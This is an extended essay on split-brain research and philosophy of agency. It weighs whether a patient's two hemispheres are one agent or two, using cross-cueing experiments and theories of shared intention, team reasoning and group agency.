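The surgery does not divide the structures below the cortex, and Schechter thinks this raises the most interesting and difficult objection to her view. Those structures would pose no problem if they only carried sensations in and commands out, but they do more than that, and many findings suggest that some interaction between the hemispheres is direct. In her book, Schechter examines apparent cases of direct interaction involving the wider visual field, associations between meanings, emotion, attention and movement. She replies overall that the remaining direct interaction is not substantial and is not the main reason split-brain subjects behave so normally. She concludes that R and L are two thinkers that are "neither physically nor psychologically discrete".

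Emotion is the hardest of these cases for Schechter. When an experimenter shows the right hemisphere something funny or alarming, the subject may express amusement or anxiety aloud without being able to say what he saw. She says that neuropsychologists accepted early on that emotion stays unified after the surgery, partly because so much of its circuitry lies below the cortex, and so studied emotion less thoroughly than vision.

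Schechter came to doubt the strength of the evidence. The stimuli in the clearest cases were powerful enough to make people laugh aloud or jerk back in their chairs. If R sees a picture and laughs, L can hear the laugh and conclude that the picture was funny, as a stranger in the next chair could. The lower structures might also set off changes throughout the body, which R and L then sense and interpret separately. In either case the emotion would cross indirectly. Schechter grants that R and L must interact more closely than this, through subtler bodily and hormonal changes.

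Her explanation works better for the laugh than for a change of mood. A distressing picture can seem to affect the mood of the hemisphere that did not receive it, and a mood is harder to infer from a single movement. Godfrey-Smith notes that doctors and scientists who work with these patients tend to think, informally, that some states belong to both sides at once. He agrees that the evidence for this is far from clear, but is surprised that Schechter's book gives the idea so little space. Schechter had already discussed the idea with Roelofs, who asked why two minds that share so much of a brain should not also share some states. She replied that she found the possibility interesting and was not sure she was against it.

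Shared moods alone would not defeat the two-thinkers argument. It requires only that thinking go on mostly within each side, and a man could have a single mood while his percepts on one side failed to inform his judgements on the other. The objection would succeed if percepts, judgements and intentions often interacted directly across the two sides, since the argument relies on the ordinary relations among these states. That could be true of some patients and false of others, as Schechter allows in the case of N.G.

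### Subjects who seem to be one

Schechter suspects that people are really persuaded by their impression that each split-brain subject is one person, not by the subcortical objection. She says she shares this impression, but she attributes much of it to things that have little to do with psychology. A split-brain subject has one face, one mouth and one pair of eyes, and people usually count bodies first and then assign a mind to each.

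Critics often object that a split-brain subject behaves in too unified a way to be two agents. Schechter complains that they rarely explain what "unified" means. If it means that R and L don't seem to have conflicting intentions, it is unclear what a conflict would look like in one body. Two agents also need not conflict, because they can want the same things and coordinate well, as conjoined twins constantly do.

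Critics also say that subjects behave too normally outside the laboratory. Schechter could find only one study devoted to this, by Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie (1985). An observer followed six split-brain subjects for a few days and interviewed their families, and all six had lasting oddities of behaviour. WashU's *Splitting the difference* (2018) reports that, besides the familiar trouble with dressing, some subjects were so indecisive that making breakfast took hours.

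This counts against the confident claim that their daily lives are normal. It is only weak evidence that there are two agents, because a single agent with a damaged brain could also take hours over breakfast. Schechter calls the study too ambiguous to support her view, and claims only that the study does not undermine it. She thinks one kind of unity is well established, which is that neither R nor L seems to recognise that the other exists. No ordinary pair of people is like this, and she uses the difference to argue that R and L are parts of one person. But this unity does not make their percepts and decisions interact any more directly.

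### The same turn of the head

When something moves on the left, a person's head turns automatically towards it, which lets the left hemisphere see it too. We can apply both Hurley's criteria and Schechter's test to this head turn in three different people. Hurley counted centres of consciousness and Schechter counts thinkers, but each count is meant to tell us whether the hemispheres belong to one mind.

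| Whose head turns | Hurley's criteria | Schechter's test |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an intact brain | One, because the turn is automatic | One, because her hemispheres also interact directly |
| A split-brain patient whose hemispheres routinely coordinate this way | One, because the turn is automatic | Two, if the rest of their interaction is mainly indirect |
| Hurley's imaginary acallosal person, who has relied on such movements since infancy | One, because she has always done it automatically | Two, if each side could think without the other |

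The tests disagree about the last two people because a process can be automatic without being direct. It matters to Hurley that the patient does not decide to inform himself of anything. It matters to Schechter that the right hemisphere's percept does not itself produce a judgement in the left. The percept leads to a movement, and the left hemisphere then receives its own information about the scene.

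Hurley's defenders could question whether an automatic turn counts as an action. If actions have to be intentional, then no action came between the two percepts, and their interaction would be direct on the wording of Schechter's blog post. But the 2015 article refers to behaviour and sensation, and on that wording the interaction is indirect even if the turn isn't an action. Schechter's reason for drawing the distinction supports the same answer. She holds that indirect interactions are too varied to define kinds of mental state, and those that involve automatic movements are varied too. For example, if the moving thing was a mouse, it may have gone by the time the head has turned, and L will see an empty floor.

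This reason is weaker when the movement is very reliable. Suppose that in Hurley's imaginary person, whatever one hemisphere perceives almost always leads, through a tiny turn of the head, to the right judgement in the other. The interaction would then be regular enough to support a generalisation about percepts and judgements. Schechter could still call it indirect, but she would need another reason to think this matters. Godfrey-Smith takes a related possibility seriously for real patients. He suggests that if a mind is a pattern of activity, a patient might have one such pattern in everyday life and two during an experiment, though this would require part of the pattern to run outside the brain.

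Even a perfectly reliable turn of the head would only give both hemispheres the same view. Suppose the patient's head turns towards a glass of wine on his left, which R has already decided to drink. L sees the glass too, but learns nothing about R's decision and may decide to leave the wine alone. R and L would still have intentional autonomy, and Schechter could still count two agents. To make them one agent, the movement would have to unify their decisions as well as what they see.

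## What the split-brain experiments show about coordination

Most split-brain experiments test whether information gets from one hemisphere to the other, and few test how decisions are made. The results still matter for counting agents, because they help to show which route the information takes. Suppose a patient responds correctly to something that reached only the "wrong" hemisphere. In *Split brain*, a joint review published in 2020, researchers on both sides of the current dispute discuss three possible explanations:

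- Nerve fibres below the cortex, which the surgery left intact, carried the information across.
- The hemisphere that received the information moved the arm on its own side of the body. Each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on that side, which researchers call ipsilateral control.
- The hemispheres cued each other through movement and sensation.

More than one of these could be true, and only the third is coordination through the environment. There may also have been no transfer of information, and one hemisphere may have made a good guess.

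### Monkeys with their heads held still

Blocking part of a loop through the body can show whether the loop contributes to coordination. Gazzaniga (1969), in *Cross-Cuing Mechanisms and Ipsilateral Eye-Hand Control in Split-Brain Monkeys*, did this with four split-brain monkeys and three control animals. Each monkey faced a row of ten levers. When it pressed a separate lever, one of the ten lit up at random, and it received grape juice if it pressed the lit lever.

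Surgery had also cut the crossing of the split-brain monkeys' optic nerves, so each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. When a monkey used its left eye and left hand, its left hemisphere received the signal from the light, while its right hemisphere mainly controlled the hand. Gazzaniga tested the monkeys both with their heads free and with their heads held still by a metal cap bolted to the skull.

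The controls performed well with their heads free or held, so holding the head did not impair performance by itself. The split-brain monkeys also did well when the eye and hand were on opposite sides, as long as that eye could still see the light. When the eye and hand were on the same side, they did fairly well with their heads free but much worse with their heads held, even for lights they could see. They took longer to respond and became agitated. Gazzaniga gave no percentages for these results, so the size of the effect is unclear.

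He concluded that the seeing hemisphere turned the head towards the light, and the other hemisphere used the position of the head and neck to guide the hand. Ipsilateral control alone does not explain why holding the head made such a difference. Fibres below the cortex also seemed an unlikely explanation, because monkeys in earlier work could still reach accurately after surgeons had cut the midline down to the medulla, at the base of the brain stem.

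With practice the monkeys improved even when their heads were held. Gazzaniga inferred that eye position was now providing the cue, but he did not test this in the monkeys. His experiment is good evidence that movement can carry information about where something is, though it gives no reason to think that one hemisphere intended to inform the other. Hurley and Schechter could both accept these findings and still disagree about the number of minds.

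### A guessing game in one body

Experimenters can ask human patients for deliberate signals, as Donald and Valerie MacKay did in 1982 with the patient J.W. They trained him to play a guessing game in which they flashed a digit in the left half of his visual field, so that it reached his right hemisphere. He guessed the digit aloud, and his left hand pointed up if the digit was higher than his guess or down if it was lower. He managed to say the right digit by using these signals.

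The game requires few signals. If the digit could be anything from 1 to 9, a player who starts at 5 and keeps roughly halving the remaining numbers needs at most four guesses.

It looks like a game between two players, one who knows the number and one who doesn't. According to the joint review, J.W. may instead have known the digit but had trouble saying it, and the game helped him find the word. People with a name on the tip of their tongue sometimes run through the alphabet for the same reason.

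The MacKays wanted to test Sperry's suggestion that a split-brain patient has two free wills. They distinguished carrying out a goal from setting priorities and judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. J.W.'s hemispheres could exchange information and instructions, but the MacKays saw no sign that each had priorities of its own. This fits the view that he was one agent, but it is weak evidence against two, because the experimenters chose the goal and taught him the rules. Two agents who both wanted to do well at the game would have had no reason to disagree.

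### Which number is higher

In 1990, Justine Sergent reported results that Hurley found even more striking than the familiar ones. Sergent flashed a numeral to each hemisphere at the same time, and patients answered by pressing a lever with either hand. They did no better than chance when asked whether the numbers were the same or different, but they answered accurately and without hesitation when asked which was higher. In a third task they could also tell when the numbers were equal, though less accurately. An hour later they still could not say whether two numbers were the same or different.

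This is puzzling because if one number is higher than another, the two must be different. Sergent suggested that information about the numbers' relative quantity crossed between the hemispheres, but information about their identity did not. According to Hurley, the experimental conditions made cross-cueing impossible.

But a hemisphere can do well at the second task without information from the other hemisphere. Suppose two different digits from 1 to 9 appear, with every pair equally likely, and one hemisphere sees only one of them. If it sees a 2, it should guess that the other digit is higher, because seven of the eight remaining digits are.

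| Digit seen | Best guess about the other digit | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | Higher than 1, or lower than 9 | 8 in 8 |
| 2 or 8 | Higher than 2, or lower than 8 | 7 in 8 |
| 3 or 7 | Higher than 3, or lower than 7 | 6 in 8 |
| 4 or 6 | Higher than 4, or lower than 6 | 5 in 8 |
| 5 | Either | 4 in 8 |

Averaged over the nine digits, the chance of being right is 56 ÷ 72, or about 78%. This figure illustrates what guessing could achieve and does not describe what Sergent's patients did. Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994), in *The disconnection syndrome*, used the digits 1 to 9 and give the same figure in their criticism of Sergent's design. If half of all pairs are the same, seeing one digit does not help a patient judge whether the two match. Guessing could therefore produce much of the contrast that Sergent found.

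Seymour and colleagues tried to reproduce her results with three other patients, J.W., V.P. and D.R. On the same-or-different task, J.W. scored 48% with his right hand and 54% with his left, neither significantly different from chance. When he had to say which digit was higher, he scored 73% and 78%, and he told the experimenters he was using the guessing strategy.

They then used only pairs of digits that were one apart, and did not score trials containing a 1 or a 9. Someone who saw a 7 now had no reason to favour either answer, because the other digit was equally often 6 or 8. J.W. dropped to 49% with his right hand and 56% with his left, and D.R. scored 51%, all consistent with chance. J.W. did no better when he could look at the digits for longer. V.P. scored 57% and 60%, slightly but significantly above chance, though brain scans suggested that some of her callosal fibres had survived.

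This does not fully explain Sergent's findings, because her patients sometimes scored above 78%, as Seymour and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that each hemisphere might have been readier to respond when it saw a larger digit, and that the readier hemisphere controlled the hand. Two people in separate rooms could do something similar if each pressed a buzzer sooner for a higher number. The first buzz would show who had the higher number, although neither person knew the other's. A response can therefore depend on the information in each hemisphere even if no single thinker has compared the two.

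Part of the difference may also come from which patients were tested. Sergent's best results came from L.B. and N.G., and L.B. often performed more like someone with an intact brain than other split-brain patients did. Two of his three scans after surgery showed a small patch of material near the back of the corpus callosum, though the most recent showed a complete cut. These results make L.B. a less secure example of two minds than J.W., although Schechter counts both as examples.

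### Words joined on paper

A split-brain patient's hemispheres can both contribute to a drawing without either having information from the other. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that Alan Kingstone and Gazzaniga published in 1995. They showed the patient J.W. the word "bow" in one half of his visual field and "arrow" in the other. With his left hand he drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two words.

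The experimenters then showed "hot" to his right hemisphere and "dog" to his left. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Volz and colleagues take this as evidence that each hemisphere controlled the left hand in turn. The drawing of a bow and arrow had seemed to show a single idea only because those objects normally go together.

The drawing of ten o'clock that Downey discusses may have a similar explanation. One hemisphere could draw a clock, and the other could see it and set the hands to ten. The two words would then be combined on the page. These drawings are good evidence that J.W. did not combine the meanings of the words before he drew. They are weaker evidence about how many agents were drawing, because one agent might retrieve two words separately and draw them one after the other.

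### How little a cue has to carry

Cross-cueing can seem an implausible explanation when nobody has seen the patient make a signal. But a choice among a few known options requires very little information. If there are *n* equally likely options, the number of bits needed to pick one is log₂ *n*, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For four possible positions on a screen:

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

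Two small movements that either happen or don't, such as a glance and a tightening of the jaw, can signal which of four places an object is in. Signalling which of a thousand objects it is would take about ten such movements. This supports Volz and colleagues' expectation that patients should find it easier to cue where something is than what it is. Using the same few pictures repeatedly also makes it easier to cue which one was shown.

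These figures are a minimum. The receiving hemisphere must also detect the movements and respond to each correctly. The calculation does not show that any patient does this.

Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard found something close to it in 1971. Volz and colleagues report that L.B. and C.C. could say which of two numbers had appeared on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than when it appeared on the right. L.B. could also name any number from 2 to 9, taking steadily longer for higher numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". With this method, one well-timed cue is enough to pick out one of eight numbers. It was unclear whether the cue was a tiny muscle movement or a signal inside his brain.

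### Responding across the whole visual field

The current dispute began with experiments by Yair Pinto and colleagues. According to the British Psychological Society, they tested two patients over several years. Their 2017 paper, *Split brain*, reports that scans had confirmed a complete cut through the corpus callosum in both patients.

Schechter sorts their experiments into two types. In a response experiment, something appeared on one side and the patient responded to it with the left hand, the right hand or speech. However they responded, the patients knew when something had appeared, and they recognised its position, orientation and identity well above chance. This was also true on trials where they felt very confident. On the textbook account, a patient should be unable to respond to something on the left with the right hand or speech. In a comparison experiment, two things appeared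 and the patient had to say, for example, whether they were the same. The patients could do this when both were on one side, but not when they were on opposite sides.

Pinto and colleagues concluded in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) that surgery had divided perception but left a single conscious agent. The joint review describes a patient who matched pictures better on the left and matched pictures to words better on the right, regardless of how the patient responded. This supports their conclusion, because switching hands should have made a difference if each hemisphere could control only its own responses.

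Volz and colleagues reply that each of the three explanations in the joint review (cross-cueing, ipsilateral control and fibres below the cortex) could still account for some of the responses. They also say that a patient could report the position of something on the wrong side but not its identity, which they would expect from cross-cueing. Pinto and colleagues write in their summary that patients recognised identity too. If so, cross-cueing is less convincing, unless there were few pictures to choose from.

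Pinto and two co-authors replied in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). According to Volz and colleagues, Pinto's team argued that cueing should take extra time, but patients were not significantly slower when they had to respond with the hand on the wrong side. This is a reasonable objection to slow, deliberate cueing, but it does not rule out ipsilateral control, which would not need extra time. Volz and colleagues add that patients had many years to become fast at cueing.

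Speech provides a better test, because ipsilateral control of the hand cannot explain a correct spoken answer. L.B. and C.C. had been noticeably slower to name numbers on the left. Reaction times would be most useful for the experiments with spoken answers, but according to Volz and colleagues, Pinto's group did not report them. Schechter suggests another explanation for those answers, which is that R may be able to say single words or very short phrases, and the tasks seem to have required no more. She also warns that equal accuracy with either hand would mean less if patients were doing unusually badly with both.

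The failure to compare across the midline is difficult for everyone to explain, because a left hemisphere with enough information to name a picture on the left should also be able to compare it with one on the right. Seymour and colleagues report that J.W. could name a digit on the left if there were only two possibilities, but could not say whether it matched a digit on the right. They suggest that his right hemisphere prepared one of two spoken responses without passing on the digit itself. Pinto's patients might likewise have produced responses in a unified way without there being a single thinker who knew what was on both sides.

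The division is only partial, even in vision. Corballis (2010) reports that patients cannot match simple features such as brightness and size across the midline. But according to the joint review, they can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. They can also tell whether two dots, flashed one after the other on opposite sides, look like one moving dot. Cueing could explain this only if a bodily movement conveyed the precise timing of a flash, so fibres below the cortex seem a more likely explanation.

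Pinto and colleagues treated high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. A later paper, *Visual integration across fixation*, casts some doubt on this. The patient DDC was very confident about matching items across the midline but did it very poorly, so his confidence did not show that he had the information he needed. The same study attributed his success at step-by-step tasks to a slow, conscious process that survives surgery. Hurley took deliberate coordination as evidence of two centres of consciousness, so her criteria suggest the opposite interpretation.

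Volz and colleagues also offer evidence for two streams of visual consciousness. In one experiment, patients could remember two sequences of patterns, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides, while people with intact brains were no faster. These results are good reasons to think that the hemispheres can work independently, but independent processing is not enough to make two agents. As the joint review points out, when people with intact brains track moving objects, each hemisphere follows those on the opposite side, yet the person seems to experience the whole scene.

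### New patients and a centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, re-examined the dispute by testing four new patients in Germany. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum, and one, BT, still had about a centimetre of the splenium, the part at the back.

In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other one.

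| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm intact | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

TJ's results are the clearest. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, yet she could accurately use that hand's thumb to show where the hand had been touched. The results for the others are less secure because there were so few trials. For example, NR named three of five objects held in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it was not significantly better than chance, but a test with only five trials could easily have missed some ability.

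Bekir and colleagues found no evidence of the unified control that Pinto's group described, and they conclude that cross-cueing might explain the earlier results. Several members of Bekir's team, including Volz and Gazzaniga, had already defended this explanation. The team's findings on touch also contrast with those of de Haan, Fabri and colleagues (2020) in *Unified tactile detection and localisation in split-brain patients*.

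Some of the German patients later did a computerised version of Pinto's task while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reports that the results gave no indication of unified control. The abstract does not give the number of patients or their scores. At the same symposium, Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, again argued for a single agent, though more cautiously. The 2017 paper concluded that surgery does not create two conscious perceivers, while his abstract says it does not *necessarily* create two conscious agents.

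Discover notes that Pinto's patients had their operations decades before the tests, and that Pinto and colleagues accepted that such patients might develop ways to reintegrate information. Bekir's three patients with complete cuts were all tested within three years of surgery. Patients might integrate information better over time because they gradually master cross-cueing, as Downey holds, or because their remaining nerve connections become more effective. To separate these explanations, researchers could follow the German patients for many years and record small movements of the face and eyes as well as accuracy.

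BT showed no sign of disconnection in any task, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to have trouble with touch. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues used brain scans to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. This coordination was severely disrupted after a complete cut but remained widespread in patients with some fibres intact, even when only a centimetre was left.

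A small direct connection can therefore serve most of the functions of a much larger one. But spared fibres are not always enough, since V.P. had some and still showed most of the classic signs of disconnection. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold, and that BT's brain also had six years to reorganise. Schechter's test likewise depends on how much direct interaction remains, and these cases show that we cannot estimate that amount just from how much of the corpus callosum a surgeon has cut.

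Activity in the two hemispheres can also rise and fall together without any exchange between them. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024), researchers report that after a complete cut, visual areas on the two sides seemed coordinated when patients' eyes were open, but not when they were closed. Both hemispheres may simply have been responding to the same surroundings. Another abstract describes a follow-up in which eight patients, six with complete cuts, watched a film in the scanner.

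A third abstract, from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025), concludes that connections below the cortex are not enough to support widespread coordination between the hemispheres. This makes it less likely that those connections replace the corpus callosum, but they might still carry the two bits needed to indicate one of four positions.

### A small number of patients

About a dozen people provided nearly all the human behavioural evidence described here. One of them, J.W., played the MacKays' game, drew the fire and the dog, and took part in Seymour and colleagues' experiments. If his brain was unusual, that could have affected all three results.

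Researchers are unlikely to find many more patients. UC Santa Barbara describes the operation as a rare last resort for severe epilepsy, and Pinto told the University of Amsterdam in 2017 that the number of patients was falling rapidly. The joint review therefore recommends giving the same tests to as many of the remaining patients as possible. This would make it easier to distinguish differences between patients from differences between experiments.

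There is even less evidence about how patients behave at home. Ferguson and colleagues (1985) quoted other researchers' view that nobody could detect the operation without specially designed tests. Downey repeats the quotation to support the claim that patients seem normal in everyday life. But Ferguson and colleagues also suggested that continuing conflict between the hemispheres might explain some of the oddities they had observed. To apply Hurley's criteria with any confidence, researchers would need to observe how patients ordinarily coordinate, including how often they cue themselves and whether they notice doing it.

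### Testing whether the hemispheres decide separately

None of these experiments directly measures what Schechter calls intentional autonomy. Naming a digit and pointing to a light are tasks with correct answers, so two agents with the same information would usually respond alike. The joint review proposes giving patients a free choice among four options, which they would indicate by imagining something, such as a particular activity. Researchers would then use brain scans to work out which option each hemisphere had chosen, without relying on movements that both hemispheres might influence.

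If the hemispheres chose independently and had no preferences, they would agree on about a quarter of trials. But agreement above this level would not show that they had decided together. Suppose each chose the first option 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. Even if their choices were independent, they would agree on 52% of trials:

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

Researchers would therefore need to check whether the hemispheres agree more often than they would if each followed its own preferences. They would also have to rule out cueing before treating any extra agreement as a sign of one agent.

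Disagreement would be harder for defenders of a single agent to explain, though they could say that the scan detected a passing thought rather than a decision. The test would be more convincing if the choices had consequences. For example, the patient could learn that each option leads to a different reward, and the researchers could check whether each hemisphere's choice predicted the next action of the hand it mainly controls.

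## When coordination is cooperation and when it makes a single agent

Coordination requires only that one part's behaviour fits another's because of some influence between them. Two people in rocking chairs can end up rocking in time although neither is trying to do anything with the other. Cooperation in the strict sense requires at least two agents, each of whom intends that they do something together and knows that the other intends it too. So if a split-brain patient's hemispheres turned out to decide separately, their coordination when he buttons a shirt might not be cooperation, though it would be natural to call it that.

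### Two people carrying a table

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are carrying a table downstairs. In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman set out conditions for what he called "shared cooperative activity". Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, picks out three features of it: the participants respond to each other, they are committed to the activity, and they are committed to supporting each other. For Ruth and Daniel, Bratman's conditions come to this:

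- Each intends that they carry the table together.
- Each intends that they do so partly because the other intends it, and by way of plans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
- Each responds to the other's intentions and movements along the way.
- Each would help the other with a new problem, at least in some circumstances.

Two plans mesh if some way of moving the table would carry out both. Ruth's plan to use the back door meshes with Daniel's plan to go slowly, but not with a plan to use the front door. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists a further condition, that each person's continued intention to do the activity depends on the other's.

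The second condition excludes trickery. If Ruth gets Daniel to lift his end of the table by telling him there is a coin underneath, and then starts walking, the table moves, but not because he intends that they carry it. The fourth condition excludes what Bratman calls "pre-packaged cooperation". Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that people might plan every step together and then do their parts without any further interaction. The planning could be a shared cooperative activity even though carrying out the plan was not.

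Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, bases her account on joint commitment instead. People become jointly committed by openly expressing their readiness, sometimes just with a nod, and no one can cancel the commitment alone. In her example, José is walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, tell him to start walking again, and rebuke him. He also needs her agreement to leave early.

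Ruth and Daniel probably committed themselves when she asked "Ready?" and they both lifted. If Daniel puts down his end and walks off, Gilbert would say that he owed it to Ruth to carry on. Bratman (2008) notes that these obligations need not be moral. On Bratman's own account, the shared activity ends when Daniel leaves, and whether he has wronged Ruth depends on something else, such as whether he had promised to help.

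The accounts also disagree about a case in which Ruth and Daniel each privately decide to stop at the next landing. On Bratman's account, they no longer share an intention to take the table down to the street, but on Gilbert's they are still jointly committed to doing so until both agree to stop. Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", but Ruth can rebuke Daniel only because he is another person who could have kept his side of the commitment.

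### Adapting to someone else's plans

Gold and Sugden argue that Bratman's basic conditions are too permissive. Their example is Hawk–Dove, a game in which two people want the same resource. Each can offer to share it (dove) or demand all of it and be ready to fight (hawk). The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player: dove | Second player: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| First player: dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
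| First player: hawk | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose everyone knows that the first player always demands everything and the second always backs down. This is a Nash equilibrium, because each is doing the best she can given what the other does. Each also knows what the other intends and has adapted her own intention to it. But they are not cooperating, because the second player is giving way to a bully.

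Bratman requires each participant to aim at the success of the other's intention. Gold and Sugden don't see how this excludes the case, but the payoffs may explain how. The second player gets nothing if the first player's demand succeeds and would get 2 if the first player unexpectedly offered to share, so she has no reason to want the first player's intention to succeed. Ruth, by contrast, wants Daniel to keep hold of his end.

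This answer fails when both players want the same outcome. Two people might each hope that the other's plan succeeds and still decide what to do on their own. Gold and Sugden conclude that we should look at how people formed their intentions, because the intentions alone may not show whether those people are acting together.

### Team reasoning

Their main example is a game known as Hi-Lo. Two players choose between A and B without communicating.

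| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both should obviously choose A, but standard game theory cannot show this. Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses A. Choosing A is then worth 2*p* on average, and choosing B is worth 1 − *p*, so A is better when:

2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3

A player who knows only that the other is rational cannot work out whether *p* is above 1/3, because each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If each expected the other to choose B, B would be the rational choice for both.

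The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a different way of reasoning about such games, called team reasoning. A player who reasons this way first asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. In Gold and Sugden's version, she reasons roughly as follows:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that each of us identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single unit acting for a single objective.
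3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants the best result for the group.
4. It is common knowledge that our both choosing A is the best combination.
5. So I should choose A.

If the group has only one member, this becomes ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden think both kinds of reasoning are valid, but that a person cannot use both at once, because she has to settle whether the unit acting is herself or the group.

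People find Hi-Lo easy. Gold and Sugden report an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which 56 students played two versions, one with payoffs in the ratio 10 to 1 and the other with payoffs in the ratio 10 to 9. In each version, 54 students chose the better option. This does not show that they reasoned as a team, because someone who thought her partner was choosing at random would also choose the better option. Even in the 10 to 9 version, she would only need the chance of her partner choosing it to be more than 9/19 (about 47%).

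Two people can therefore make the same pair of choices whether they each reason alone or reason as a team. Gold and Sugden call the intentions collective only when the two people reason as a team.

### Which unit should act

Theorists disagree about what leads someone to reason as a member of a group. Bacharach thought it depended on whether "we" was among the concepts she used to think about her situation, which she does not choose. He applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In experiments where people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50% cooperate. Bacharach's explanation is that some players think of the game as a problem for "us" and others do not.

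Hurley had made a more ambitious claim in *Natural Reasons* (1989). She thought we should consider which units of agency are possible in the circumstances, ask which of them ought to act, and contribute to the best one. If Ruth and Daniel can get the table downstairs as a pair but neither can do it alone, that is a reason for each to act as part of the pair. In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2016) includes Hurley among those who trace the standard puzzles of game theory to individualism about agency.

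Her claim means that one human body need not always correspond to one unit. But the unit that ought to act may not be the one that does. Two strangers stranded by a flood might do much better as a team yet never form one. Even if a split-brain patient is the best unit for shopping, he may not act as a single agent when he shops.

Team reasoning also does not require a new agent to exist. Butterfill (2025) distinguishes three ways of explaining shared intention: by one mental state that belongs to several subjects, by an aggregate subject whose parts include other subjects, or only by a structure of ordinary individual states. Gold and Sugden describe how members of a group reason and make no claim about whether the group itself exists as an agent. They read Bratman as explaining group agency by the mental states of individuals. Ruth and Daniel could therefore be both cooperating in Bratman's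 sense and reasoning as a team.

To apply team reasoning to Schechter's R and L, suppose a split-brain patient plays Hi-Lo with his hands. Each hand presses A or B, and he earns 2 if both press A, 1 if both press B, and otherwise nothing. If R and L each believe "I control both hands", neither sees any need to coordinate. Each decides to press A with both hands. R moves the left hand, L moves the right, and the patient earns 2. R and L have acted as a good team would, but each has reasoned like someone playing alone.

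The difference would show if R and L had different information. Suppose an experimenter tells R that A is the better option and L that B is. The left hand presses A, the right hand presses B, and the patient earns nothing. Two people who knew they had received separate instructions would want to compare them before choosing. R and L would have no reason to do this if neither knew the other existed.

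### A court that contradicts itself

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups really are agents. They use a problem that arises when groups vote on connected questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
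|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court would contradict itself if it followed the majority on every question. It would hold that both conditions for liability are met and that the defendant is not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, along with the question of group minds.

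List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority would not solve the problem in general. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent opinions the members might have, gives each member equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

To stay consistent, the court has to depart from the majority on at least one question. It could vote on the first two and deduce the answer to the third, but it would then find the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he is not. List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its judgements consistent can hold views that we could not predict just from what most of its members think about each question. This gives us a reason to attribute attitudes to the court, since its earlier rulings may explain its verdict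 better than the judges' own opinions about liability do. Someone who objects that there are only three judges following a rule could make a similar objection about a person, who is made up of parts carrying out processes.

A split-brain patient has no majority vote between his hemispheres, but he may have some way of making their contributions consistent. When Sperry's subject opens his eyes and sees that he has drawn a dollar sign, he takes back his answer that it was a question mark. This resembles a court noticing a contradiction in its rulings, except that he notices the contradiction only when he can see the drawing. The patients tested by Pinto and colleagues could not reliably compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field, so they could not have noticed every mismatch. By List and Pettit's standard, a patient seems closer to being a single agent at home, where both hemispheres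 can usually receive the same visual information, than in the laboratory.

### Rational unity

Carol Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), ties agency to a commitment to overall rational unity. Such an agent tries to remove contradictions from its beliefs, weigh its aims against each other, and do what it has most reason to do, taking everything into account. It need not succeed, since ordinary people often contradict themselves and give in to temptation. Gold and Sugden note that, on this approach, an agent's boundaries need not match a human being's.

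Carrying the table does not make Ruth and Daniel one agent by Rovane's standard. Ruth wants their plans for the stairs to fit together, but she sees no need to make Daniel's political beliefs consistent with hers. Gold and Sugden make a similar point about two strangers pushing a car. The strangers can reason as a team, but they would not be a single agent on Rovane's or Pettit's view.

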